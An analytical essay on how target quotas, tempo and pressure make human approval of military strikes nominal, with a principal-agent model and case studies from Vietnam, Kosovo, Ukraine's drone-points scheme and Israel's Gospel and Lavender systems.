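# Quotas, tempo and the penalty for delay: how institutions turn human approval of military targets into a formality

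## How a targeting cell approves a strike, and when approval is only nominal

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each one with a weapon or other response. In a large force, this is done by a targeting cell, the staff group that finds, checks and nominates targets and passes them to someone with authority to order a strike. Software does a growing share of the finding and ranking. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence feeds and help staff nominate and rank targets. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

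US military leaders have repeatedly promised that people will keep the final decision on each strike. David Deptula, a retired general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that AI may support the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, but must not control it. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

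One explanation for doubts about human approval concerns the institution rather than the software. If a command counts targets, leaves reviewers little time to check them, and penalizes reviewers for delay, approval may become a formality regardless of how the target list was produced. Judging that claim requires knowing what approval involves.

### One target, from nomination to assessment

The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting. It divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance; target development and prioritization; capabilities analysis; the commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and execution; and combat assessment. In *A choking(?) engine of war*, a study of targeting in the 2003 Iraq war, Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022) describe these phases as the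 military's idealised picture and point out that in real operations they overlap, run in parallel or lose some of their checks. The Pentagon approved a new edition of the doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Amoussou (2026) relays in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. It has not released the text.

Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse holds missiles. The commander has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most and who may validate them. The analyst nominates the warehouse for development and opens an electronic target folder, which will hold the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Once the folder meets a set standard of detail and passes the command's quality control, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

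A targeting cell gets much of its information about a building from shared databases it does not control. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only users from the organisation responsible for a record can change it in the controlled part of the main military intelligence database. An analyst elsewhere who learns that a warehouse has become a clinic must send that organisation a change request and wait. The same instruction warns in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies, a warning quoted in Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016).

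Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies from outside the command help assess whether the intelligence on the target is accurate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional. A commander requests it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or may have both military and civilian uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' findings do not bind the commander. Validation determines whether striking the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. Every candidate target must pass it, usually before a board.

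Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. This check will miss a clinic that nobody has entered on the register. If the warehouse passes these checks, it goes on the joint target list. That list is part of what soldiers often call a target bank, the stock of approved or nearly approved targets from which a command draws its strikes. Component commanders, who lead the air, land and sea forces, then nominate targets from the bank for a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list.

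In the third phase, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. Waldman and Paradis (2022), in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making*, describe a kind of points system in which strikes that threaten more civilian harm get a higher level, require stricter precautions and need approval from a more senior officer. The exact criteria are classified. They say the system aims to keep the risk of collateral damage below 10 percent, and below 1 percent for critical infrastructure. Cases beyond the regional command's limits go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate covers harm around the target and assumes the target was identified correctly, so a low estimate for the neighbouring houses would not show that a supposed warehouse is really a clinic.

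Military lawyers advise throughout the process. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to “do everything feasible to verify” that its objectives are not civilians, civilian objects or specially protected. The article sets no minimum time for this check. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Waldman and Paradis note that the US targeting manual borrows its language on precautions.

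Legal review can stop a bad strike. In a reply to *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott's essay on Israeli targeting, a former military lawyer named Cox described taking part in thousands of file reviews and raising concerns that several times prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. Cox also insisted that a lawyer need not see every file, because such review is good practice when there are enough staff, and in a large war there may not be.

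In phase four, the commander may approve, reject or modify the ranked list as a whole. By then staff have condensed each folder into a short brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the plan. A commander can hardly review hundreds of folders in full, so the approval depends on checks made by others lower in the chain. During execution, the unit confirms that the warehouse is at the location given in the file and is still worth striking. Assessment after the strike covers damage to the target, the weapon's performance, any collateral damage and whether to strike again. Its listed products do not include a review of the original file, so an error from phase two can remain undetected after the strike unless the count of collateral damage exposes it.

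Software is now used mostly in the early steps. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven has included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024, and that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds and that language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems do comparable work, Lavender for people and Gospel for buildings. A third Israeli tool, Fire Factory, appears to span phases two and three. Elliott considers this dangerous because it merges the staff who identify targets with the staff who choose weapons. Cox answered that the two groups already work side by side and that separating them would put more civilians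 at risk.

Elliott observes that analysts can use the same list as a starting point for investigating each entry, or they can treat an entry's presence on the list as its validation.

### How much time, and what happens if nobody acts

The warehouse is a planned target because the cell knows it exists and can schedule the strike. Danielsson and Ljungkvist say this deliberate targeting normally spans 24 to 72 hours, while Waldman and Paradis cite lead time of up to ten days in the manual and a typical minimum of 24 hours. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up during the current period, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. The cell then works through a shorter sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and validates the target in the fourth step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in both cases but accept that a dynamic target's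 file may hold less detail.

A time-sensitive target is one that the joint force commander has singled out for immediate action and accepted a higher risk in advance to strike. Staff usually strike such targets dynamically, though they can do much of the preparation beforehand. Strikes in self-defence fall under the standing rules of engagement instead, and a unit on the ground can call for one without going through the targeting cycle. An Air Force officer told the *New York Times* that by late 2018 self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of US sorties in the war against the Islamic State, a figure that Waldman and Paradis cite as evidence that the exception had become the rule. If the figure is even roughly right, the sequence above applied to only a minority of that campaign's strikes.

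Forces also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. A system with a human in the loop does not strike without approval, while one with a human on the loop strikes unless a supervisor intervenes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first arrangement to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the second to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. A weapon's engineering does not determine which arrangement applies. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

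Official wording allows for either real or nominal approval. US policy requires “appropriate levels of human judgment”, a phrase with no formal definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence uses “appropriate human oversight”, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. At a government symposium in 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). The unreleased 2026 doctrine reportedly goes further. Commanders would monitor actions that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so, according to the summary of Bloomberg's reporting in SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*

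These rules concern weapons, and the software that draws up a target list is not a weapon. Members of the House Armed Services Committee want to close that gap with their version of the 2027 defence bill, which would have the Pentagon extend its autonomy directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. For now, a force can formally require human approval even if the person responsible approves whatever the list contains and so stops no strikes.

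### A test for nominal approval

Approval is nominal when someone gives the sign-off the rules require, but that sign-off has almost no chance of stopping a wrong target. To identify nominal approval in practice, an investigator needs two kinds of evidence: that reviewers almost never refuse a target, and that they lack at least one of the things they need to refuse one, which are time, information, authority and incentive.

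Approval can be nominal because the reviewer lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to refuse a strike, and each of these leaves evidence. Whether reviewers have enough time can be judged by comparing the minutes available per file with the minutes the checks take. Israeli intelligence sources have described reviews of about 20 seconds, and Manson is concerned that Maven's process moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. A reviewer lacks information if the screen shows a score or a summary without the underlying reports, or if the only source for checking the machine's claim is the data that produced it. A reviewer lacks authority if a superior can bypass an objection. Incentive is the hardest to document because it depends on what happens to people who refuse.

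A low refusal rate does not by itself show that approval is nominal, because the proposals may be good. Let *w* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *d* the share of those that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a good target, the refusal rate is *w* × *d*, and the share of proposals that are wrong but approved is *w* × (1 − *d*). Suppose two cells each receive 1,000 proposals and catch 9 wrong ones, so both refuse 0.9 percent. If 10 of the first cell's proposals were wrong and 90 of the second's were, the first approves one wrong target and the second approves 81.

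The number that matters is *d*, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, and armed forces do not normally publish it. They could estimate it by slipping files with known errors into the queue, or by tracing mistaken strikes back to the people who signed for them. Counting refusals can also make review look stricter than it is. When a list holds more targets than the available aircraft can strike, staff cut the lowest-ranked ones for lack of aircraft, not because they doubt the evidence. Elliott reports that the Israeli academic Tal Mimran has claimed that lawyers and commanders at times reject targets the software proposed. His claim is evidence against a refusal rate of exactly zero, but it cannot show that the review worked without a count of the refusals and some idea of how many proposals were wrong.

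### The institution or the individual

If an investigator finds that approval was nominal, the cause may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Fatigue is likely to make this bias worse. On this account, the reviewer sincerely believes the target is valid because they have given the machine's proposal too much weight.

The institutional account attributes nominal approval to the orders reviewers work under. Every reviewer has an approval threshold, which is how sure they must be that a target is valid before approving it. A target quota (the number of targets a command orders or expects a unit to produce in a given period), a fast tempo or a reprimand for delay can lower that threshold. The reviewer may see that the file contains little evidence and sign it anyway.

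The two accounts make different predictions about the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch.

| What changes | If the institution is the cause | If individual psychology is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The command drops its quota and its penalties for delay; the software stays the same | Reviewers catch many more | Little changes |
| Staff compile the list by hand; the orders stay the same | Little changes | Reviewers catch more |
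| Rested and retrained reviewers take over; software and orders stay the same | Little changes | Reviewers catch more |

In real cases, pressure to produce targets, fatigue and reliance on the machine usually overlap. Commanders set the length of shifts, so their orders are partly responsible for fatigue, and a hurried reviewer has more reason to rely on the machine. Pressure to produce also brings weaker proposals into the queue, so refusals could rise even if the review is as poor as before. The predictions therefore concern the share of errors that reviewers catch.

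Elliott's reading of the Gaza war is close to the reverse of the table's first row. On this reading, the Israeli tools aided analysts before October 2023 and became a means of validation once the war brought haste and a demand for retaliation. If the orders changed and the software did not, that would favour the institutional account. But the intelligence sources behind the press reports allege that Unit 8200, the Israeli cyber-intelligence organisation that set Lavender's search criteria, loosened those criteria in the first weeks of the war, so the software may have changed too.

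## Why counting targets weakens the checking of targets

A commander can easily see how many targets a cell produced yesterday. To learn how well the cell checked them, the commander would have to reopen the files or wait for a bad strike and trace the mistake back. Economists have a standard model for a worker who has two duties when the employer can measure only one.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and good writing, which the test did not measure. Factory piece rates carry the same risk, because workers may produce more at lower quality if the employer can count the output but cannot judge how good it is.

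The formal argument applies to a targeting cell once its terms are renamed. An analyst spends *c* hours checking files and *p* hours producing them. The employer cannot observe the checking and sees only a count that rises with *p*. The analyst receives a fixed wage plus a bonus *α* for each unit counted. The analyst finds effort equally burdensome on either task and will willingly work a normal day without a bonus. The work is worth nothing to the employer if *c* is zero.

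With *α* at zero, the analyst works the normal day and has no reason to prefer either task, so the employer can get the best split by asking for it. With any positive *α*, moving an hour from checking to production raises the analyst's pay and takes no extra effort. The analyst therefore moves every hour, which reduces *c* to zero and makes the work worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the best contract here pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

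Real targeting is less stark, since an unchecked target may still be valid and most analysts presumably care whether they help to kill the wrong people. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general version, in which the tasks compete only partly. Let *k* be the hours of checking that one more hour of production displaces. The employer should reward production only if an extra hour of it is worth more than *k* extra hours of checking. Otherwise the best reward is negative, and the employer should discourage the output it can count. If the two tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the case for a reward is stronger. Some targeting work is like that, since an analyst who gathers fresh imagery to build a file is also checking it, but the two tasks compete once the analyst has no spare hours.

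None of the armed forces in this section's cases paid staff cash per target. The model still applies, because the reward can be anything the worker values, such as a promotion, a few days of leave or avoiding a reprimand.

The model also implies that easily measured tasks should go in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only for the first. US doctrine partly does this by having analysts nominate targets and other people vet and validate them. The separation protects the check only if the command does not judge the validators by the same total. If it counts approved targets, every refusal makes the validators look less productive too.

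### What a quota does to one analyst's day

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose an analyst has ten hours. A careful file takes five hours and is wrong 5 percent of the time, while a quick one takes one hour and is wrong 20 percent of the time.

| Daily quota (illustrative) | Careful files | Quick files | Wrong targets per day | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 5% |
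| 6 | 1 | 5 | 1.05 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |

A quota of ten files a day leaves the analyst no time to prepare even one carefully. The error rate rises fourfold and the analyst produces five times as many files, so the number of wrong targets rises twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 a day. A command that tracks only the error rate will underestimate this increase by a factor of five.

The commander has a reason to favor the quota, because it also raises the number of valid targets from 1.9 a day to 8. Whether that gain justifies the additional errors depends on how much harm a wrong target does, which the daily total doesn't measure. Of the eight targets the quota adds each day, 1.9 are wrong, or nearly one in four, but the commander may assume they are about as good as the first two.

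In principle, a later reviewer could bring wrong approvals back down to 0.1 a day, but would have to catch 95 percent of the errors while handling five times as many files as before.

### When the measure becomes the goal

The multitask model explains where the effort goes. Two older observations concern what happens to the number itself.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that it was originally a claim that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Other writers have since stretched it to cover almost any misuse of a metric. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data.

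Suppose an air force notices that the enemy weakens most in the weeks when it strikes the most targets. That pattern may hold while planners choose targets for their value. If the command then orders a higher total, planners can reach it by choosing empty barracks and bridges that are already down, and the total no longer indicates how much the enemy has weakened.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. Campbell illustrated both effects with American police forces that were under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Some officers corrupted the statistic by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. The pressure also distorted justice, because burglars caught in the act could get a lighter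 sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed.

A targeting cell that splits one military compound into four entries inflates its count and misleads any commander who believes it, but harms no one else. If the cell instead raises its count by approving a doubtful house as a command post, the people in the house may die.

### When the clear targets run out

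Targets, like hours, are in short supply. A force can find only a limited number of an enemy's headquarters, depots and launchers, and a sensible command strikes the clearest of them early. If the quota stays the same or rises, the cell has to fill it from the less clear targets that remain.

In another invented case, a cell has 300 candidate targets. Based on the evidence, each of the best hundred is 95 percent likely to be valid, each of the next hundred 80 percent, and each of the last hundred 50 percent. A commander who asks for 100 targets gets about 5 wrong ones. Asking for 200 yields about 25, and asking for 300 about 75. About a quarter of the full list is wrong, but this average understates the error rate among the last hundred, which is about half.

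The cell has met its quota by lowering its approval threshold. More staff would not help, because even if an analyst had a week for each file and found that the last hundred targets were as likely to be wrong as right, the cell would still have to approve them to meet its quota. Faster software can save hours and find targets that people missed, but it cannot increase the number of depots the enemy has. Where software scores the candidates, the cell may be able to lower the threshold just by changing one cut-off.

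This argument applies when demand for targets grows faster than the supply. A high count alone doesn't show that this has happened, because a war that moves into new territory exposes new targets, and better sensors can find clear ones that were missed before. The signs would be complaints that targets are scarce, broader definitions of a target, and more errors among the later additions. The following three cases show these signs to very different degrees.

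### Vietnam: the body count

US commanders in Vietnam adopted the body count partly because earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been implausibly large and impossible to verify. Counting only the bodies left on the battlefield seemed more cautious. Senior officers then began using the count to judge individual units.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who had served in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded there. Jones, of the US Army War College, reports that 64 percent replied, or about 111 people. Of these, 61 percent said that counts of enemy dead were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the ratio of enemy to American dead a misleading measure of progress. One general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing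 their commands.

Kinnard also overheard a senior general and a colonel discussing the count, an exchange repeated in his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013). When the colonel said that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, the general threatened his job by answering that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find.

The survey is good evidence that the count was corrupt, because the respondents had run the war and had little to gain by admitting it. However, a third of the generals did not answer, and those who did were looking back after several years. The survey is weaker evidence that the count changed who was killed, because a false report can inflate a total without any additional deaths.

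The main case is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division carried out in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969 under Major General Julian Ewell. According to *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008), the division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and captured 748 weapons, or one for every 14 or 15 bodies. It lost 267 soldiers. In March 1969 it reported 76 enemy dead for each American killed, compared with a historical US average of ten.

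Army officials explained the missing weapons by saying that the ground was swampy and that much of the fighting took place at night or from the air, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*. The US command also told *Newsweek* that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas. These points could explain part of the gap, but they fit less well with a finding by Edwin Deagle, then a major in the division. He analysed its statistics and told Turse that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 percent of the weapons. Unless that battalion had unusually dry ground or a different kind of enemy, how the units fought must also have mattered.

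A 1972 Army Inspector General report, which HistoryNet quotes, found "a fairly solid case" that civilian casualties may have reached several thousand. *Newsweek*'s reporters, whose notes Turse obtained, had found that US firepower wounded 76 percent of the 1,882 injured civilians treated at one provincial hospital during the operation.

Accounts of how this happened are consistent with a falling threshold for approving targets. A soldier who wrote anonymously to the Army's chief of staff in 1970 said that troops shot anyone who ran, and that helicopters hovered over farmers until they were frightened into running. William Taylor, a major at the time, told Turse about a flight with Ira Hunt, then a colonel and one of Ewell's closest subordinates. A door gunner fired on two people in a rice field, and Hunt reported them as enemy dead because they were wearing black pajamas. Taylor objected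 that field workers wore black pajamas. Louis Janowski, an adviser in the Delta, wrote that Viet Cong made up about the same share of those killed in a related helicopter programme as of the population. If Janowski was right, the crews identified targets no better than chance.

The anonymous soldier also described a check failing under pressure from above. An artillery observer would refuse to fire on a village because the map marked it as populated. The battalion commander would then curse over the radio and declare that the unit was in contact with the enemy, which allowed the observer to fire even though the rule protecting the village formally remained in force.

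The Vietnam record documents pressure and rewards, but Turse gives no fixed number of kills that the 9th Division had to reach, so a numerical quota there is an inference from that pressure. An internal Army report said that if leave, rest periods and decorations depended on the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be practically irresistible. At the strategic level there were explicit figures. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *1966 Honolulu Conference* recounts that in 1966 the Johnson administration gave the US command several quantitative goals, including one that rewarded protecting people, which was to bring 60 percent of South Vietnam's population under protection within the year. Historians still argue over whether killing the enemy took priority in practice, and *Planning for a War in Paradise* (Daddis, 2019) maintains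 that the conference's non-military aims were more than publicity.

The commanders rejected the whole account. Hunt said in 2006 that it was unbelievable that soldiers would shoot innocent civilians just to raise a count. *Sharpening the Combat Edge* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974) credits the two generals' analysis of combat data with sizable gains in performance, but concedes that they often could not tell which factors had produced the gains. The generals denied any obsession with the body count. Several of their own officers contradicted them, including Robert Gard, who succeeded Hunt as the division's chief of staff and said that Hunt had pressed for a high count "big time".

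The case is an imperfect guide to targeting cells. Helicopter crews and infantry officers made most of these decisions within minutes, with no file to review, and free-fire zones had already loosened the rules on who could be shot. But no software proposed the targets, so deference to a machine cannot explain what went wrong.

### Kosovo: two thousand targets

NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 is closer to the modern process, with target folders, lawyers and several layers of approval. Allied leaders had expected a few days of bombing, but the campaign lasted 78. The planners used up their prepared targets early, and Wesley Clark, the American general in command, then pressed for a list of 2,000. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), Benjamin Lambeth's history for the RAND Corporation, describes the demand, as did American newspapers at the time. The number was a goal for the list,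 not a daily quota for each analyst.

On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to a congressional committee that July. An officer had the procurement agency's correct street address but used a crude method to locate it on the map, comparing house numbers on parallel streets. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Later reviewers did not independently check the location. One intelligence officer raised doubts with colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

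It was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had proposed on its own, and the agency did not normally put together target packages. In April 2000 Steven Lee Myers of the *New York Times* reported that the hunt for more targets had drawn in a CIA office that specialised in weapons proliferation and had little experience of choosing what to bomb. A command short of targets can lower its standard of evidence or accept nominations from people it would not otherwise have asked.

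The connection between the 2,000 figure and the embassy is still an inference. Tenet blamed the map method, the databases and the review, and an outdated database can mislead even an analyst with plenty of time. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident. One error, however grave, also cannot show a trend. To show that the demand for numbers made the list worse, an investigator would need to compare the error rate of targets added in May with that of targets chosen before the war.

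### Ukraine: points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has gone further than either of these campaigns in attaching an explicit reward to each target. Under a government scheme called the Army of Drones Bonus, drone units earn points for what they hit and exchange them for drones and other equipment in an online store, Brave1 Market. In mid-2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, a damaged one 20 and a mobile rocket launcher up to 50. The reward for killing an infantryman has changed most, rising from 2 points to 6 and then to 12 by November 2025, when the *Guardian* reported on the scheme. Capturing a soldier earns about ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange.

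A unit must upload video of the strike, and staff away from the front examine the footage before awarding anything. By contrast, the units that benefited from the body count largely compiled it themselves. This outside review also fits the multitask model. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely, because the rates would otherwise ruin it.

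The reward seems to work as an incentive. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who ran the scheme, said that after the value of an infantryman rose from 2 points to 6, the number killed doubled within a month. Other things may have changed that month, including the supply of drones and the number of units sending in video. Still, a government that changes point values to redirect its crews clearly expects them to respond.

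Soldiers have described some of the side effects that Campbell's law would predict. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* (2025) quotes complaints that units spent time disputing who had made a hit, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action to collect more points. Others objected to turning killing into a game or a business. Attacking a wrecked vehicle wastes a drone and distorts the war effort, but it is not the kind of targeting error that endangers civilians. These complaints are not evidence that points have led crews to attack civilians.

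Video footage can confirm that a drone hit a tank, but it is much less reliable for establishing whether a man in a trench was trying to surrender or whether someone on a path near the front was a soldier. Reviewers also see it only after the strike, when they can still withhold the reward but it is too late to save anyone. A penalty for unlawful hits would give crews a reason to look harder before striking, provided that reviewers could recognise such hits in the footage.

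Ukraine publishes a list of the points that units earn for hits, but doesn't require any unit to reach a total. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, set a national goal of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month and said that video had confirmed 35,000 deaths the month before. Reaching the goal would take about 43 percent more confirmed kills. If Russia puts enough soldiers within reach of the drones, crews could manage that without lowering their standard. If Russia pulls its soldiers back, crews will have fewer clear targets but will still be offered points for each hit.

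## Target production in Gaza

Ukraine's scheme counts hits, whereas the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) built a unit to produce targets. One person who worked there said staff believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

Most of what outsiders know about the unit comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war that began after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The magazine does not name any of them.

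### The unit and its software

Unit 8200 had long kept a target bank of Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, and filling it was slow. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald carried in December 2024. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021, wanted to use machine learning to speed this up. In a book written under a pen name, Sariel described a human bottleneck both in finding new targets and in deciding to approve them. Sariel left the decision to attack with people but treated their approval as one cause of slow production.

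The army created the Targets Administrative Division to produce targets faster. +972 Magazine dates it to 2019. According to The Jewish Press (2024), Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until early 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet in June 2023 that the army had founded it three years earlier, which would mean 2020. Kochavi said it had hundreds of officers and soldiers and used AI to turn data into targets.

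Its best-known tool is the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other sites. In the Post's account, the Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms, and analysts use it to search a shared store of intercepted calls, satellite and drone footage and social media posts. One algorithm searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) covers an IDF post of 2 November 2023 that gives a similar description, in which a human analyst also decides whether a recommendation goes any further.

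According to +972 Magazine, the Lavender program analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, learns the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to either group's military wing. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses can raise the rating. Officers choose the cut-off above which a person becomes a potential target. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracks people whom officers enter into it and alerts an officer when one of them goes home, so that the officer can mark the house for bombing.

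The ratings depend on whom the developers counted as Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. A model trained on their data will also give high ratings to others who use their phones the way civil servants do.

### What the output figures measure

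In the most quoted comparison, Kochavi told Ynet that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the new machine produced 100 a day during the 11-day war of May 2021. He was comparing a slow year with the busiest days of a war, so the comparison overstates what the software did on its own. An officer of Unit 8200 later told an audience at Tel Aviv University that data science had helped the army hit 450 targets in that war. At 100 a day, the machine would have produced 1,100 targets in 11 days. If both figures are right, the army struck fewer than half of the machine's targets, or the machine ran for only part of the war.

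In early November 2023, the IDF said its target division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, according to a *Guardian* article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes. The Washington Post describes the same announcement as a claim that the Gospel had helped the IDF to bomb 12,000 targets. If the figure counts identified targets, it could include years of entries from the old bank and so would not measure wartime output.

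Strike totals are a better guide to demand. The table shows +972 Magazine's figures for each campaign and the daily averages calculated from them.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

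Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day. In 2023 it struck more than twice as many a day for five weeks. If the division had still been adding only 100 targets a day, the bank would have shrunk by about 330 a day, or some 11,500 over the five weeks. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that the bank did run low, and that the army used the Gospel to refill it quickly with hundreds of targets.

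Many of the early targets had little to do with finding hidden militants. Of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days, the IDF classed 1,329 as "power targets", a category of high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the purpose was to put pressure on civilians. If a building was listed mainly for the shock its collapse would cause, better checking of the intelligence would not have removed it from the list.

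The largest figure is the 37,000 Palestinians whom Lavender had marked as suspected militants at its peak. It counts people whose rating passed the cut-off, whether or not they were attacked, and it rose and fell as officers moved the cut-off. The IDF denies that any such kill list existed.

### The demand for more targets

The source who worked in the Targets Administrative Division described preparing targets from a checklist, without time to examine any of them deeply. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the source said. This resembles the multitask model, in which rewarding the output an employer can count draws effort away from checking. The source did not say what happened to someone who produced too few targets, and may have been describing the years before the war, since the magazine interviewed both former and serving personnel.

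The clearest account of wartime pressure comes from a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. Superiors constantly demanded more targets, B. said, and "really shouted at us." By B.'s account, the staff used up their targets quickly, and on days when nobody with a high enough rating was left to strike, they lowered the approval threshold and attacked people with lower ratings. At times the definition of a Hamas operative became so broad that Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

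Another source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system in one day, without being ordered or shouted at, because the number of attacks had fallen. The source said this had made sense at the time, but in retrospect seemed a serious decision for someone of that rank to make alone. The officer had internalized the expected pace enough to treat a drop in strikes as a problem to fix.

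Sophia Goodfriend heard similar accounts from intelligence veterans interviewed for the London Review of Books in 2024. A reservist she calls David had joined a unit that watched people in Gaza but did not select targets. When the war began, the army turned it into a targeting unit, and many of the people it had been watching became possible targets, including a large number who were uninvolved in Hamas's military operations. David said the commander felt a need to show some success so that the military leadership would support the unit's work, and that "they lowered their standards." The evidence was getting worse as demand for targets rose, because mobile networks were down and Hamas members had thrown away their phones. Alon, an analyst who returned to his old base two days after the attack, said commanders wanted to bomb hundreds of targets a day.

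Goodfriend cites the Israeli sociologist Yagil Levy, who argues that by the late 2010s, years before October 2023, the military already measured success by the number of targets it generated and the percentage of assassinations it carried out. Faster production also changed who was worth pursuing. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence staff could once invest heavily only in top commanders, but that after 2019 they had the resources to locate much lower-ranking people as well.

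A soldier's testimony to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, describes the same demand for more targets. The soldier drew up a list of places to strike in case Hamas captured someone from the unit, and submitted it to superiors for preliminary approval. They sent it back because it did not have enough targets. The soldier had only aerial footage and did not know whether there were civilians in the buildings. The testimony is undated and does not concern Lavender, so it cannot confirm what B. said.

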